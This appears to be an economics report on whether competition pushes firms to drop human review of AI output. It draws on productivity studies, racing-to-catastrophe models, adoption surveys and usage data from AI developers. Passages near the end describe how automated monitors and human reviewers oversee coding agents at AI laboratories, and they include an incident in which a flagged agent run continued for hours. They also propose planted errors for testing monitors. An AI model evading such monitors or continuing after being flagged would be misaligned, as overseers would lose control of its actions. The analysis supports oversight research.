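Evidence on whether AI helps firms grow is mixed. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on US manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found that adopting AI reduced productivity and profitability in the short run. Earlier adopters that survived grew faster over time. Among older businesses, about a third of the short-run loss came from abandoning structured ways of managing production. Dropping a management practice while adopting AI can therefore hurt a firm, although these practices aren't the same as checking an AI system's output.

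More recent data show little effect from AI so far. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI, so a simple comparison would show AI users growing faster even if AI contributed nothing.

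Like the trials with software developers, these studies compare AI users with non-users, so they don't show how AI users who check the output differ from those who don't. If AI users grow faster and most of them review the AI's work, the share of work that people check could even rise for a time.

### The argument for market selection and the productivity gap

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists can predict which kinds of firm will survive without assuming that managers calculate anything. Firms that make a profit survive, even if they found the right method by luck, and others copy what seems to have worked. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, drew the stronger conclusion that firms behave roughly as if they maximised profits, because those that don't will lose resources and eventually disappear. Friedman's argument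 implies that a firm can't keep paying for human review of AI out of caution when k is positive.

The main evidence against this is how much firms in the same industry differ in productivity. In Dosi and colleagues' data, a British firm one standard deviation above its industry's average is more than three times as productive per worker as a firm one standard deviation below it. If competition quickly eliminated handicaps of 8.9%, gaps of this size should be rare. Dosi and colleagues also find that an industry's productivity grows mainly because existing firms improve, and much less because better firms gain market share. They cite British and Canadian studies in which shifts in market share even reduced productivity.

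Large gaps between firms are weak evidence against market selection if the firms at the bottom keep changing. With the persistence that Decker and colleagues estimate, half of a plant's lead or lag disappears in under two years, so large gaps at any moment are compatible with few firms lagging for long. Some of the gap also reflects better machines or higher quality, which cost money too. But the estimates of σ above are still low, and they come from how firms with a given lead actually grew, not from the size of the gaps. Lasting differences in profit, like those in Secchi's study, also suggest that many firms can stay behind for years.

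Alchian's version fits this evidence better than Friedman's. It requires only that surviving firms make some profit, which a firm with a healthy margin can do while paying for review. It also includes copying, which seems to be the fastest channel. So the argument that competition will remove oversight depends less on customers leaving careful firms than on managers deciding that careful firms are wasting money, which they could do even when k is negative.

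### The missing measurement

No study has measured selection on oversight. The estimates of σ above all concern general productivity, mostly in manufacturing and before modern AI. To measure selection on oversight, researchers would need to know how much of its AI output each firm checks and track the firm's revenue, prices and survival. They would also need to record when and why firms changed their practice, so that they could distinguish firms copying each other from some firms outgrowing others.

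Such a study would have to be large. Suppose half the firms in a sample review their AI systems' work and κ is 8.9%. If σ is 0.5, the two groups' growth differs by about 4.5 percentage points a year. With the variation in growth that Dosi and colleagues found in France, one year of data on about 630 firms would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the larger variation they found in the UK, about 2,500 firms would be needed. If σ is 0.1, the number needed with the French variation rises to about 16,000.

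Firms that choose to drop review may also differ in other ways, such as having more reliable AI systems or less to lose from errors. A comparison would be more convincing if something outside the firms' control changed the amount of review. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI could provide such a change, if researchers start collecting data before the duties take effect. It would be cheaper to study whether firms copy competitors that reduce review, because a survey could ask managers who recently reduced it whether they had seen a competitor do so first.

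## How easily rivals can enter and take customers

A firm that pays for human review when its rivals don't will lose customers only if they have another supplier available and can switch to it. Market contestability is how easily entrants and rivals can win those customers, which is different from how many firms there are. Even a monopolist is under heavy pressure if a new supplier could open next month and take its customers. Competition among ten established firms may put very little pressure on any of them if each firm's customers have built their own systems around its service.

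Contestability also differs from selection strength (σ), which is a speed. If firms with oversight have 90% of a market and 40% of their customers can't realistically leave, their share won't fall below 36%, however high σ is, unless managers drop review for other reasons.

Whether a customer can realistically leave depends on how much there is to gain. Moving pays if

**switching cost < price cut × monthly spending × months with the new supplier**

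In the invoice example with an error rate of 2%, a rival without review can cut its price by up to 8.9%. For a customer who expects to stay with the rival for two years, that cut is worth about 2.1 months of spending. If connecting the rival's service to the customer's accounting software costs more than that, the customer does not switch.

### Entry, switching costs, markups and prices

Economists can't observe contestability directly, but they can measure several things that depend on it.

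| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and exit rates | The share of firms that open or close each year | Few firms may enter because the threat of entry already keeps prices low |
| Switching costs | The money and time a customer needs to change supplier | An average hides customers who could leave tomorrow |
| Markups | How far prices exceed costs | A high markup may pay for earlier research, or for a better product |
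| Pass-through | The share of a cost saving that reaches prices | One firm's saving moves prices less than a saving that all firms share |

Markups and pass-through are connected. One example that Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, work through is a textbook model in which two firms sell identical products, each decides how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. The same model can describe review. Suppose that both firms review their AI systems' work and earn a margin of m per task, and then one of them drops review and saves the net oversight penalty, k. The price falls by a third of k, and that firm's share of sales rises from 50% to

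**(3m + 2k) ÷ (6m + k)**

If k is $8.90, the firm without review ends up with 63% of the market when the original margin was $15, and 84% when the original margin was $5. The firm with review loses all its sales only if the original margin was less than about $2.97.

At a starting margin of $15, the firm that dropped review now earns about $21 per task, and the firm that kept it earns about $12. The firm with review can survive on $12, but if it drops review too, both earn about $18. So in this model, firms have a reason to drop review long before they are in danger of closing. The model lets customers switch at no cost, so real customers would probably switch less.

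### When customers reward a lax check

Customers sometimes prefer the firm that checks less. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State, most of them repair shops. The law requires strict testing, but drivers want their cars to pass, and a satisfied driver may bring back repair and service work worth thousands of dollars a year. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

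A higher pass rate could mean that the cars were cleaner. To test this, the researchers compared cars that take different tests. Cars built before 1996 take a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can fake by testing another car. For newer cars, the inspector reads the car's own computer. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the older cars, whose results are easier to manipulate, and cleaner cars wouldn't explain that difference.

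Bennett and colleagues also found that each additional competitor, up to the sixth, had an effect, but a smaller one than the competitor before it. New facilities responded to competition with more leniency than established ones, and facilities whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less. The last result is the most useful here because it separates contestability from the number of firms. The same number of rivals had less effect where customers were harder to win.

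Where the state fixes the price of an emissions test, leniency is one of the few ways to attract drivers, and a lenient test doesn't necessarily cost less to perform. The emissions data therefore show that customers can reward lax checking, but not how strongly they would respond to the lower price a firm can offer when it drops human review of its AI.

Carmakers are a second case. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports that researchers found more emissions cheating when competition was fierce. They measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers.

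Evidence from credit ratings is less consistent. Bond issuers often pay for their own ratings, and they prefer high ones. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, grew in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. The industries that used Fitch more may have differed in risk, which could explain the earlier result.

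For government bonds, the effect of competition on ratings seems to depend on who the competitor is. In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share and lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

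Competition can also improve quality. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets kept more goods in stock when they faced more competition, although other studies of factories and retailers found the opposite. Shoppers can see an empty shelf immediately and shop elsewhere. But a driver whose car pollutes heavily benefits from a lax emissions test, while other people breathe the exhaust.

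AI services include both kinds of case, and many fall between them.

| AI service | Who suffers from a missed error | What the buyer can see | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the buyer's own products against safety rules | Mostly the public | The result, which the buyer wants to be a pass | Emissions tests |
| Processing invoices | The buyer | Errors that come to light later | Between the two |
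| Drafting text that the buyer reads before using it | The buyer | Most of the quality, at once | Stock in shops |

For invoices, whether easier entry by rivals weakens or strengthens human review probably depends on whether buyers can compare suppliers' error rates. If they can't, they see only that a supplier with careful reviewers charges more. A promise to pay for every error would help, because it would cost less for a supplier that makes few errors. The promise would also raise the supplier's borne loss (L), which gives it another reason to keep checking.

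### Entry and switching in AI markets

Contestability can differ between the companies that develop AI models and the firms that use them. For example, a new invoice-processing firm can rent a model or run an open-weight one, which anyone can download, instead of training its own.

Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's comparison of AI models, with a score of 58. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open models it cited, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The gap in points doesn't show how many months behind the open models are. It may not matter for reading invoices, because a model well behind the leader could be good enough.

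A rival may find it harder to win customers than to obtain a model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, argue that early developers gain an advantage because users' prompts and corrections help to improve the model. AI agents also learn a user's preferences and habits, so a user who switches has to train a replacement. The paper uses these effects to motivate a theoretical model but doesn't estimate how large they are. Suppliers could start to measure switching by recording how many customers leave at contract renewal when a rival becomes 5% cheaper.

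High switching costs help cautious firms by weakening competition for their existing customers, but they also make it more important to win customers before rivals do. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two developers each choose whether to deploy an AI technology now or test it first and deploy later. A developer that deploys alone in the first period keeps a larger share of the market afterwards. Deployment reveals whether the technology is safe, and the developer can withdraw it if it isn't.

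Competition can then cause two opposite mistakes:

- Both firms may deploy too early because neither wants to lose the first customers. This becomes more likely as the early advantage grows, and as the two technologies become more alike in their risks.
- A firm may wait too long because it can learn from what happens to its rival's technology without taking the risk itself.

As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome moves from the first mistake to the second. At still higher risk, neither firm deploys early, which also maximises their joint profit. The model covers the release of a technology, not human review, but firms that sell AI agents may face a similar choice. They could leave out approval steps to win customers before rivals do. Once those customers found it hard to leave, the firms could add the steps back with less risk of losing them, but competition would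 no longer give the firms much reason to.

### Harm that the whole industry shares

The number of firms matters even when no customer can switch. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry in which N equal firms each choose the share of their tasks to automate, α. Automating a task replaces a worker paid w with an AI system that costs c. The displaced worker then spends less, which costs the industry ℓ in lost sales. Because the firms share the market equally, each bears only ℓ/N of the loss caused by its own decision. Each further task is also harder to automate, at a cost of fα for the next one. (The paper calls this friction k, which already stands for the net oversight penalty here.)

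1. A firm that decides alone automates until the saving on the next task equals its integration cost plus the firm's own share of the lost sales, so w − c = fα + ℓ/N. This gives α = (w − c − ℓ/N)/f.
2. Firms that decide together count all the lost sales, so w − c = fα + ℓ. This gives α = (w − c − ℓ)/f.
3. The difference between the private and the joint choice is

**ℓ(1 − 1/N) ÷ f**

In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage and each automated task destroys sales worth 35% of the wage. If f equals the wage, firms that decide together automate 35% of tasks.

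| Number of firms | Share automated when each decides alone | Excess over the joint choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0 points |
| 2 | 52.5% | 17.5 points |
| 4 | 61% | 26 points |
| 10 | 66.5% | 31.5 points |
| Very many | 70% | 35 points |

When a second firm enters a monopoly market, half of the largest possible excess appears. After that, the number of firms matters less as more enter.

This model concerns automation rather than oversight, so it contains no reviewers or errors. The same reasoning would apply to review if one firm's errors harmed the whole industry, for example by making customers distrust every AI invoice service. In the example with k = $8.90, suppose each unreviewed task also costs the industry some amount in future profit, spread equally across ten firms. If the firms decided together, they would keep review if that amount exceeded $8.90, but a firm deciding alone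 would keep it only if the amount exceeded $89, because it would bear only a tenth of the loss.

In one extension of the model, AI also raises output, so a firm that automates more than its rivals takes some of their customers. When every firm does this, the gains cancel out, but the excess automation grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also show that free entry doesn't generally solve the problem, because with more firms, each bears a smaller share of the loss.

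*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

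Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but below this size, with few competitors, they can also make it safer because each firm has enough to pursue both speed and safety. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market but increase it in a concentrated one.

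Fewer firms would still not guarantee caution. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a monopolist chooses the socially best time to deploy only if

**harm to others ÷ the firm's liability = benefit to customers ÷ the firm's profit**

If a monopolist pays for a fifth of the damage, others bear four times as much as it does. Its choice of when to deploy is then right only if customers gain four times as much as it earns. If they gain only as much as it earns, it is too willing to deploy early. Merging all the firms in an industry would remove the 1/N problem, but harm to people outside the industry would remain.

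### Restraint that depends on seeing rivals

A firm that would be cautious if its rivals were cautious too needs to know what they are doing. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by the time the disaster rate equals the rate at which a firm's profit would grow if it moved ahead alone. A firm is willing to stop then because its rival will see it and stop too.

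How easily customers move determines where that point lies. In one of the paper's examples, the market share of the firm that is ahead grows with its lead, at a rate set by a sensitivity γ. The firms stop by the time that

**disaster rate = β + γ/2**

where β is the growth in profit from better technology when market shares stay the same. With the paper's illustrative values, the disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially, and β is 0.3. If γ is 0, the firms stop after 1.0 unit of time, with a 22% chance that disaster has already happened. If γ is 1, the limit is 3.5 units, and a race that goes that far has a 78% chance of disaster. These numbers describe no real market, but they show how much the ability to win customers by being ahead can matter.

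Restraint is harder when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Until the rival notices, the firm that stopped falls behind and the risk continues to grow. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Firms may also race when each thinks its rival may be the type that never stops, even if both would prefer to stop together. When trust is moderate, faster detection can backfire because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first.

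Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the disaster rate beyond that line is constant, two firms that have just reached it do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing when

**disaster rate > (1 − g) × growth rate of profits when both race**

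If safety advances at half of top speed and racing increases both firms' profits by 20% a year, the threshold is 10% a year. But at intermediate levels of risk, racing and keeping pace can each be an equilibrium, so firms may race just because they expect each other to. This gets worse if rivals learn about a firm's internal systems only when it deploys them, because the firm can then build a larger lead before they respond.

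Firms that want to keep human review face the same difficulty, because outsiders can rarely see who checks an invoice. Suppose that two firms would both be worse off if neither reviewed, perhaps because customers would lose trust in both. One firm could secretly drop review and gain a steady amount until the other noticed and dropped it too. Keeping review is the better choice if the other firm would notice within

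**ln(1 + later loss ÷ secret gain) ÷ interest rate**

At an interest rate of 10% a year, the limit on the time to detection is about four years if the later loss is half the secret gain, and about 11 months if it is a tenth. Audits that rivals can read could shorten that time. But if both firms earn more without review, as in the two-firm example above, neither has a reason to keep it even with perfect information.

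At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

A month later, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing more capable models. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A lead gives a developer time to pause before rivals catch up and can take its customers. The change shows a firm making a precaution depend on its competitive position, but it isn't evidence that firms are dropping review of everyday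 work, because the policy concerns model development.

At most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others. If every developer committed to pause only while it had such a lead, those without one would not be bound to pause, and the leader would be bound only until a rival came close. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. A joint slowdown wouldn't require any of them to have a lead, but each would need to see whether the others were slowing down.

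## What exposure and adoption data reveal about oversight in use

Few firms know their own catch rates, but every firm that uses AI decides whether someone checks the output, and that decision is evidence about the net oversight penalty (k). When a firm drops review, its managers presumably think k is positive, but a firm that keeps review may have a negative k or another reason to pay for it.

Let F be what a firm would lose per task by ending review, apart from the cost of errors. F includes expected fines for breaching a duty to review and the trouble of changing a routine. The firm drops review when k > F and keeps it when k < F. Since F is rarely negative, dropping review implies that k is positive, but keeping it implies only that k is below F. In the invoice example with a 2% error rate, k is $8.90, so a firm that expected to pay $12 in fines per unchecked invoice would keep its reviewers.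 An observer might then wrongly conclude that review pays for itself.

Review can train staff as well as catch errors. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers for *Working with AI* (2026). According to Head Topics, one law firm found that junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn once AI wrote the first drafts of some documents, so it had junior and senior lawyers correct those drafts together. The firm might keep this review for training even if the drafts contained too few errors to justify it otherwise.

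A firm's choice can also put a limit on a single quantity. If a firm drops the $10 check in the invoice example, its borne loss (L) must be below the break-even value given earlier, which is $488 at an AI error rate of 5% and $4,545 at 2%. Outsiders rarely know the error rate, so they usually can't tell which limit applies.

All of these limits describe what managers believe. A manager who sees corrections fall because reviewers have stopped paying attention may drop review even though k is negative. If 30% of the firms in an industry have dropped review, k probably looked positive to at least that many, but it could actually be positive for nearly all of them or for very few.

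### Exposure ratings

Researchers have much better data on which tasks AI could do than on whether anyone checks the results. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) rated tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs to complete it at the same quality. They separately rated tasks that would require extra software built on the model. They estimated that about 80% of US workers have jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% have jobs with at least half exposed.

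This test counts the time someone spends checking and repairing the AI's work to reach the same quality against the time saved, but doesn't measure it separately. On GDPval's average figures, review and rework with GPT-5 take 355 of the 404 minutes that an expert would need, so the average task fails the test. With GPT‑5.5's higher success rate and the same review time, review and rework take 170 minutes, so the average task passes. A task that needs no checking would also pass.

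Exposure measures also leave out the cost of the AI system. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the cost of computer vision systems with the wages they would save. Only 23% of the wages paid for exposed vision tasks went to tasks that would be worth automating. That percentage probably doesn't apply to language models, because a firm can use one model for many tasks instead of building a new system for each.

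Including the cost of review in such a test would further shrink the share of work worth automating. Suppose an AI system costs $3 per task and replaces $10 of labour. It passes the test if nobody checks its work, but fails if each task needs an $8 check, which raises the cost to $11. The share therefore depends on how much review firms keep, which exposure studies don't rate.

In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compares theoretical exposure with two other measures. Observed exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks for which people already use Claude, the company's AI system. Reported exposure comes from a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, who said what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. On average, reported exposure is higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure.

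The survey question comes close to measuring which tasks need no review, but "on its own" could mean either that nobody has to help the AI or that nobody has to check its work afterwards. Computer and mathematical workers are also overrepresented, at about 30% of respondents compared with 4% of US employees.

### The Census Bureau's business survey

The main official source on AI use by US firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses. It regularly asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. Until November 2025, the first question covered only the production of goods or services, but it now covers any business function. Measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, because firms began to report uses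 in areas such as marketing and finance.

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the rate then stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* reports that by May it had reached 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance.

Only firms that use AI can have stopped reviewing its output, so the share of firms that have stopped can't exceed the adoption rate, which was about 20% of US firms in May. The limit is higher when firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which used the previous winter's supplement to the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI and that they employed 32% of workers.

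Even this limit depends on whom a survey asks. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares the Census figure with two other surveys from November 2025. In one, about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. In the other, a survey of senior managers, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labour force. Some employees may use AI without their employer's knowledge, and the employer then can't report whether anyone checks the AI's output.

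The supplement covers AI use in 15 business functions, including customer service and finance. These data could show where review matters most, since errors in payments and in marketing drafts cost different amounts. The regular questions can't show whether anyone checks the output. A new question about checking would need careful wording, because a firm that reads one document in a hundred would probably answer yes to "Do employees review AI output?"

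The survey could also ask firms whether they plan to change their human review of AI. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) note, about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June was in line with that. If firms predict changes in review as well as they predicted adoption, their answers might give early warning of a decline in review.

### How much output firms say they check

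In a July 2024 McKinsey survey, published in *The state of AI* (2025), 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all AI-generated content before use. A similar share said that employees checked 20% or less of it.

If the other respondents' organisations checked between 20% and 100% of their AI content, these answers imply that the average share checked was between 36% and 78%. This average counts every organisation equally, so if the organisations that produce the most AI content checked the smallest share of it, the share of all AI content that people checked was lower than this average. The survey is also more than two years old and predates the widespread use of AI agents.

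### What people approve and interrupt

Records of actual use avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 to early 2026 and uses two kinds of data. The first comes from interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

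Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This is the shift from gate to switch described at the beginning. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median is about 45 seconds, so someone who looks away briefly may be too late to step in. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. If that share holds for experienced users, they do so in about 3% of turns.

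Approval is also weak evidence that someone checked. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives an approval rate of 93% for agents' permission requests. If people refuse the other 7%, then qe + r(1−e) = 7%, where e is the agent's error rate, q is the share of errors that users catch, and r is the share of correct requests they refuse. If r is 1%, the 7% could come equally well from an agent that is wrong 10% of the time and users who catch 61% of its errors, or from an agent that is wrong half the time and users who catch 13%.

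The second kind of data consists of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets customers build Claude into their own software. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. An AI classifier detected signs of a person in the loop for 73% of them. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected involvement where there was none.

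The 73% could still underestimate review, because a customer's own software may hold the result until an employee approves it, and Anthropic can't see that step. It could also greatly overestimate review, because a person who takes part in a conversation doesn't necessarily check each action. The figure is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum for human oversight as defined here.

Counting tool calls also gives more weight to long jobs. Suppose one agent makes 99 tool calls without approval and another makes a single call that a person approves. Human approval then covers 1% of the tool calls but half of the agents.

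Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Review may be worthwhile for these even if it isn't for the rest, since a firm can't limit its losses by undoing them. The share of these roughly 8,000 actions that a person approved would be more useful for estimating k than the average approval rate across all tool calls.

### Delegation is a poor measure of review

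Anthropic also classifies use as automation, in which Claude completes a task with little input from the user, or augmentation, in which the two work together. In September 2025, 77% of companies' use through the API was automation, according to Claims Journal (2025). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that in November, conversations in Anthropic's own app were 52% augmentation and 45% automation. The September and November figures come from different products, so they don't show a change over time.

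Collaborating with Claude isn't the same as overseeing it. Someone who has a document translated with one instruction counts as automating even if they check every line, and someone who discusses a report with Claude for an hour counts as collaborating even if they send the final version unread. People who delegate more may well check less, but these data can't show whether they do.

The June report comes closer to explaining why delegation varies. It rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output, and the rest comes from a different mix of outputs. For a blog post, the median chat or office conversation has 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude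 Code session has a single human prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remains when both use versions of Sonnet, so product design seems to affect delegation even when the AI's ability doesn't change.

### AI laboratories

AI developers publish more about their own use of agents than most firms do. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide the transfer of AI research to AI agents into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions about it. They judge that the transfer is nearly complete for doing the work, advancing quickly for review, and least advanced for decisions.

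Their most striking figure is that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. For Anthropic, they derive an even lower one:

1. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand.
2. Agents must therefore produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.
3. People review about 50 of these, which is between one in a million and one in two million.

The 50 transcripts don't show that almost all of the agents' work goes unchecked, because they are part of a search for misbehaviour after the event. That search is separate from ordinary review, in which a colleague reads code before it takes effect. The Decoder, summarising an Anthropic report, says that human code review has become a bottleneck there, which implies that people still do a substantial amount of it. The share of code that Anthropic merges without human review would be more informative than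 either figure.

A different measure, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, rates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Only the next level, full autonomy, removes the person, and Anthropic has found that no measured area of work has reached it. The share that Claude leads could therefore rise to 100% without any loss of review, or stay at 26% while supervisors stopped reading what they approved. The index also relies on AI systems to rate AI work, a risk that Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions.

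An automated check usually decides whether an agent's action takes effect. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, a monitor checks every action. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total, while people reviewed roughly 200 transcripts.

The time it takes to read agents' output helps to explain this arrangement. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents working interactively with employees logged six times as many hours as the employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A rival whose staff read none of it could have up to twice as much time for other work. If agents' output doubled again, reading all of it would take the whole week.

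Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents in the same study also spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. In the earlier formula for the speed advantage, s = 1 + d/T, this gives s = 5. That value overstates the gain from dropping review because the waiting includes time when employees are deciding what to ask for next or have gone home. An employee with several agents also loses little when one of them waits.

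Pistillo and colleagues use the same waiting time to explain why the pressure to remove people grows. Suppose a project has ten stages that each take a person a day and an AI agent almost no time. Automating the first stage shortens the project from ten days to nine, an 11% speedup. Automating the ninth also saves one day, but it shortens the project from two days to one, a 100% speedup.

They name competition as a driver of this process, which is plausible in a market where developers expect an early lead to last. However, their figures measure how far delegation has gone and don't isolate the effect of competition, since a monopolist with the same agents would face the same bottlenecks. AI developers also differ from most firms because their staff are expert in AI and they run their own models. Their experience may show other firms what to expect, but their choices are weak evidence of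 what an invoice processor would do.

Pistillo and colleagues propose using the planted errors described earlier to test monitors and human reviewers together. Airport security already tests screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray displays. Outside testers have run such tests on AI companies' automated monitors, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

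They would also measure how long a response takes. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Nearly 90% of the delay came after the review began. Hiring more reviewers might have made little difference unless they had the authority to stop the run.

### Why people check less

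A fall in review has at least four possible causes, and each would leave a different pattern in the data.

| Cause | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Competition | Firms cut review after rivals become cheaper or faster, even if their own error rates haven't changed |
| Better AI | Review falls after a better model arrives, among new and experienced users alike |
| Learned trust | Each user checks less with experience, even with the same model |
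| Changed mix of tasks | The average falls, but the rate for each kind of task stays the same |

Learned trust fits the Claude Code data best, because automatic approval doubles with experience. Some of that rise may come from users changing a default setting they never liked. People who trusted the agent from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions, which would raise the average even if nobody changed their behaviour.

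Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Whether the improvement justified this drop in interventions depends on the initial success rate, which Anthropic's post doesn't give. If the success rate rose from 28% to 56%, failures fell by 39%, the same percentage as interventions. If it rose from 10% to 20%, failures fell by only 11%, much less than interventions did. The comparison is rough because the interventions cover all sessions and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

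The longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models don't explain all of the growth. They then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that the new users and a return to ordinary work after the holidays changed the mix of sessions.

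A change in the mix of tasks can also lower the measured rate of oversight. In the API data, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If a customer had only these two kinds of task and the complex share rose from 20% to 60%, human involvement would fall from 83% to 75%, even if the rate for each kind of task stayed the same.

Competition is the hardest cause to test because these usage data don't identify a firm's rivals. The software company let more code bypass human reviewers after its management set an output target, which isn't the same as losing customers to a cheaper firm. Competition can also act through the other three causes. A manager worried about rivals might buy a better model, encourage staff to trust it and give it harder tasks. The data would then seem to support those explanations even though competition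 had caused the change.

### Data that could separate the causes

Researchers would need records of individual tasks from many firms over several years to distinguish these causes. Each record should include the kind of task, the AI model, the user's experience, and whether someone checked the output before it took effect. Anthropic already sorts Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of work, such as fixing something broken or planning a change, so measuring approval within each kind would be a reasonable start.

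Researchers can detect a change in how often people check outputs within one kind of task without enormous samples. If people check 80% of outputs in one year and 75% in the next, about 1,100 independent tasks from each year would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice, researchers would need more, because tasks from the same employee or firm tend to resemble one another.

Each cause can also be tested with its own experiment or comparison. A firm could keep some teams on an older model for a few months and see whether review falls anyway, which would be evidence against better AI as the cause. A software supplier could randomly assign new users to start with either manual approval of each action or automatic approval, and see how many change the setting. That would show how much of the apparent trust comes from the default.

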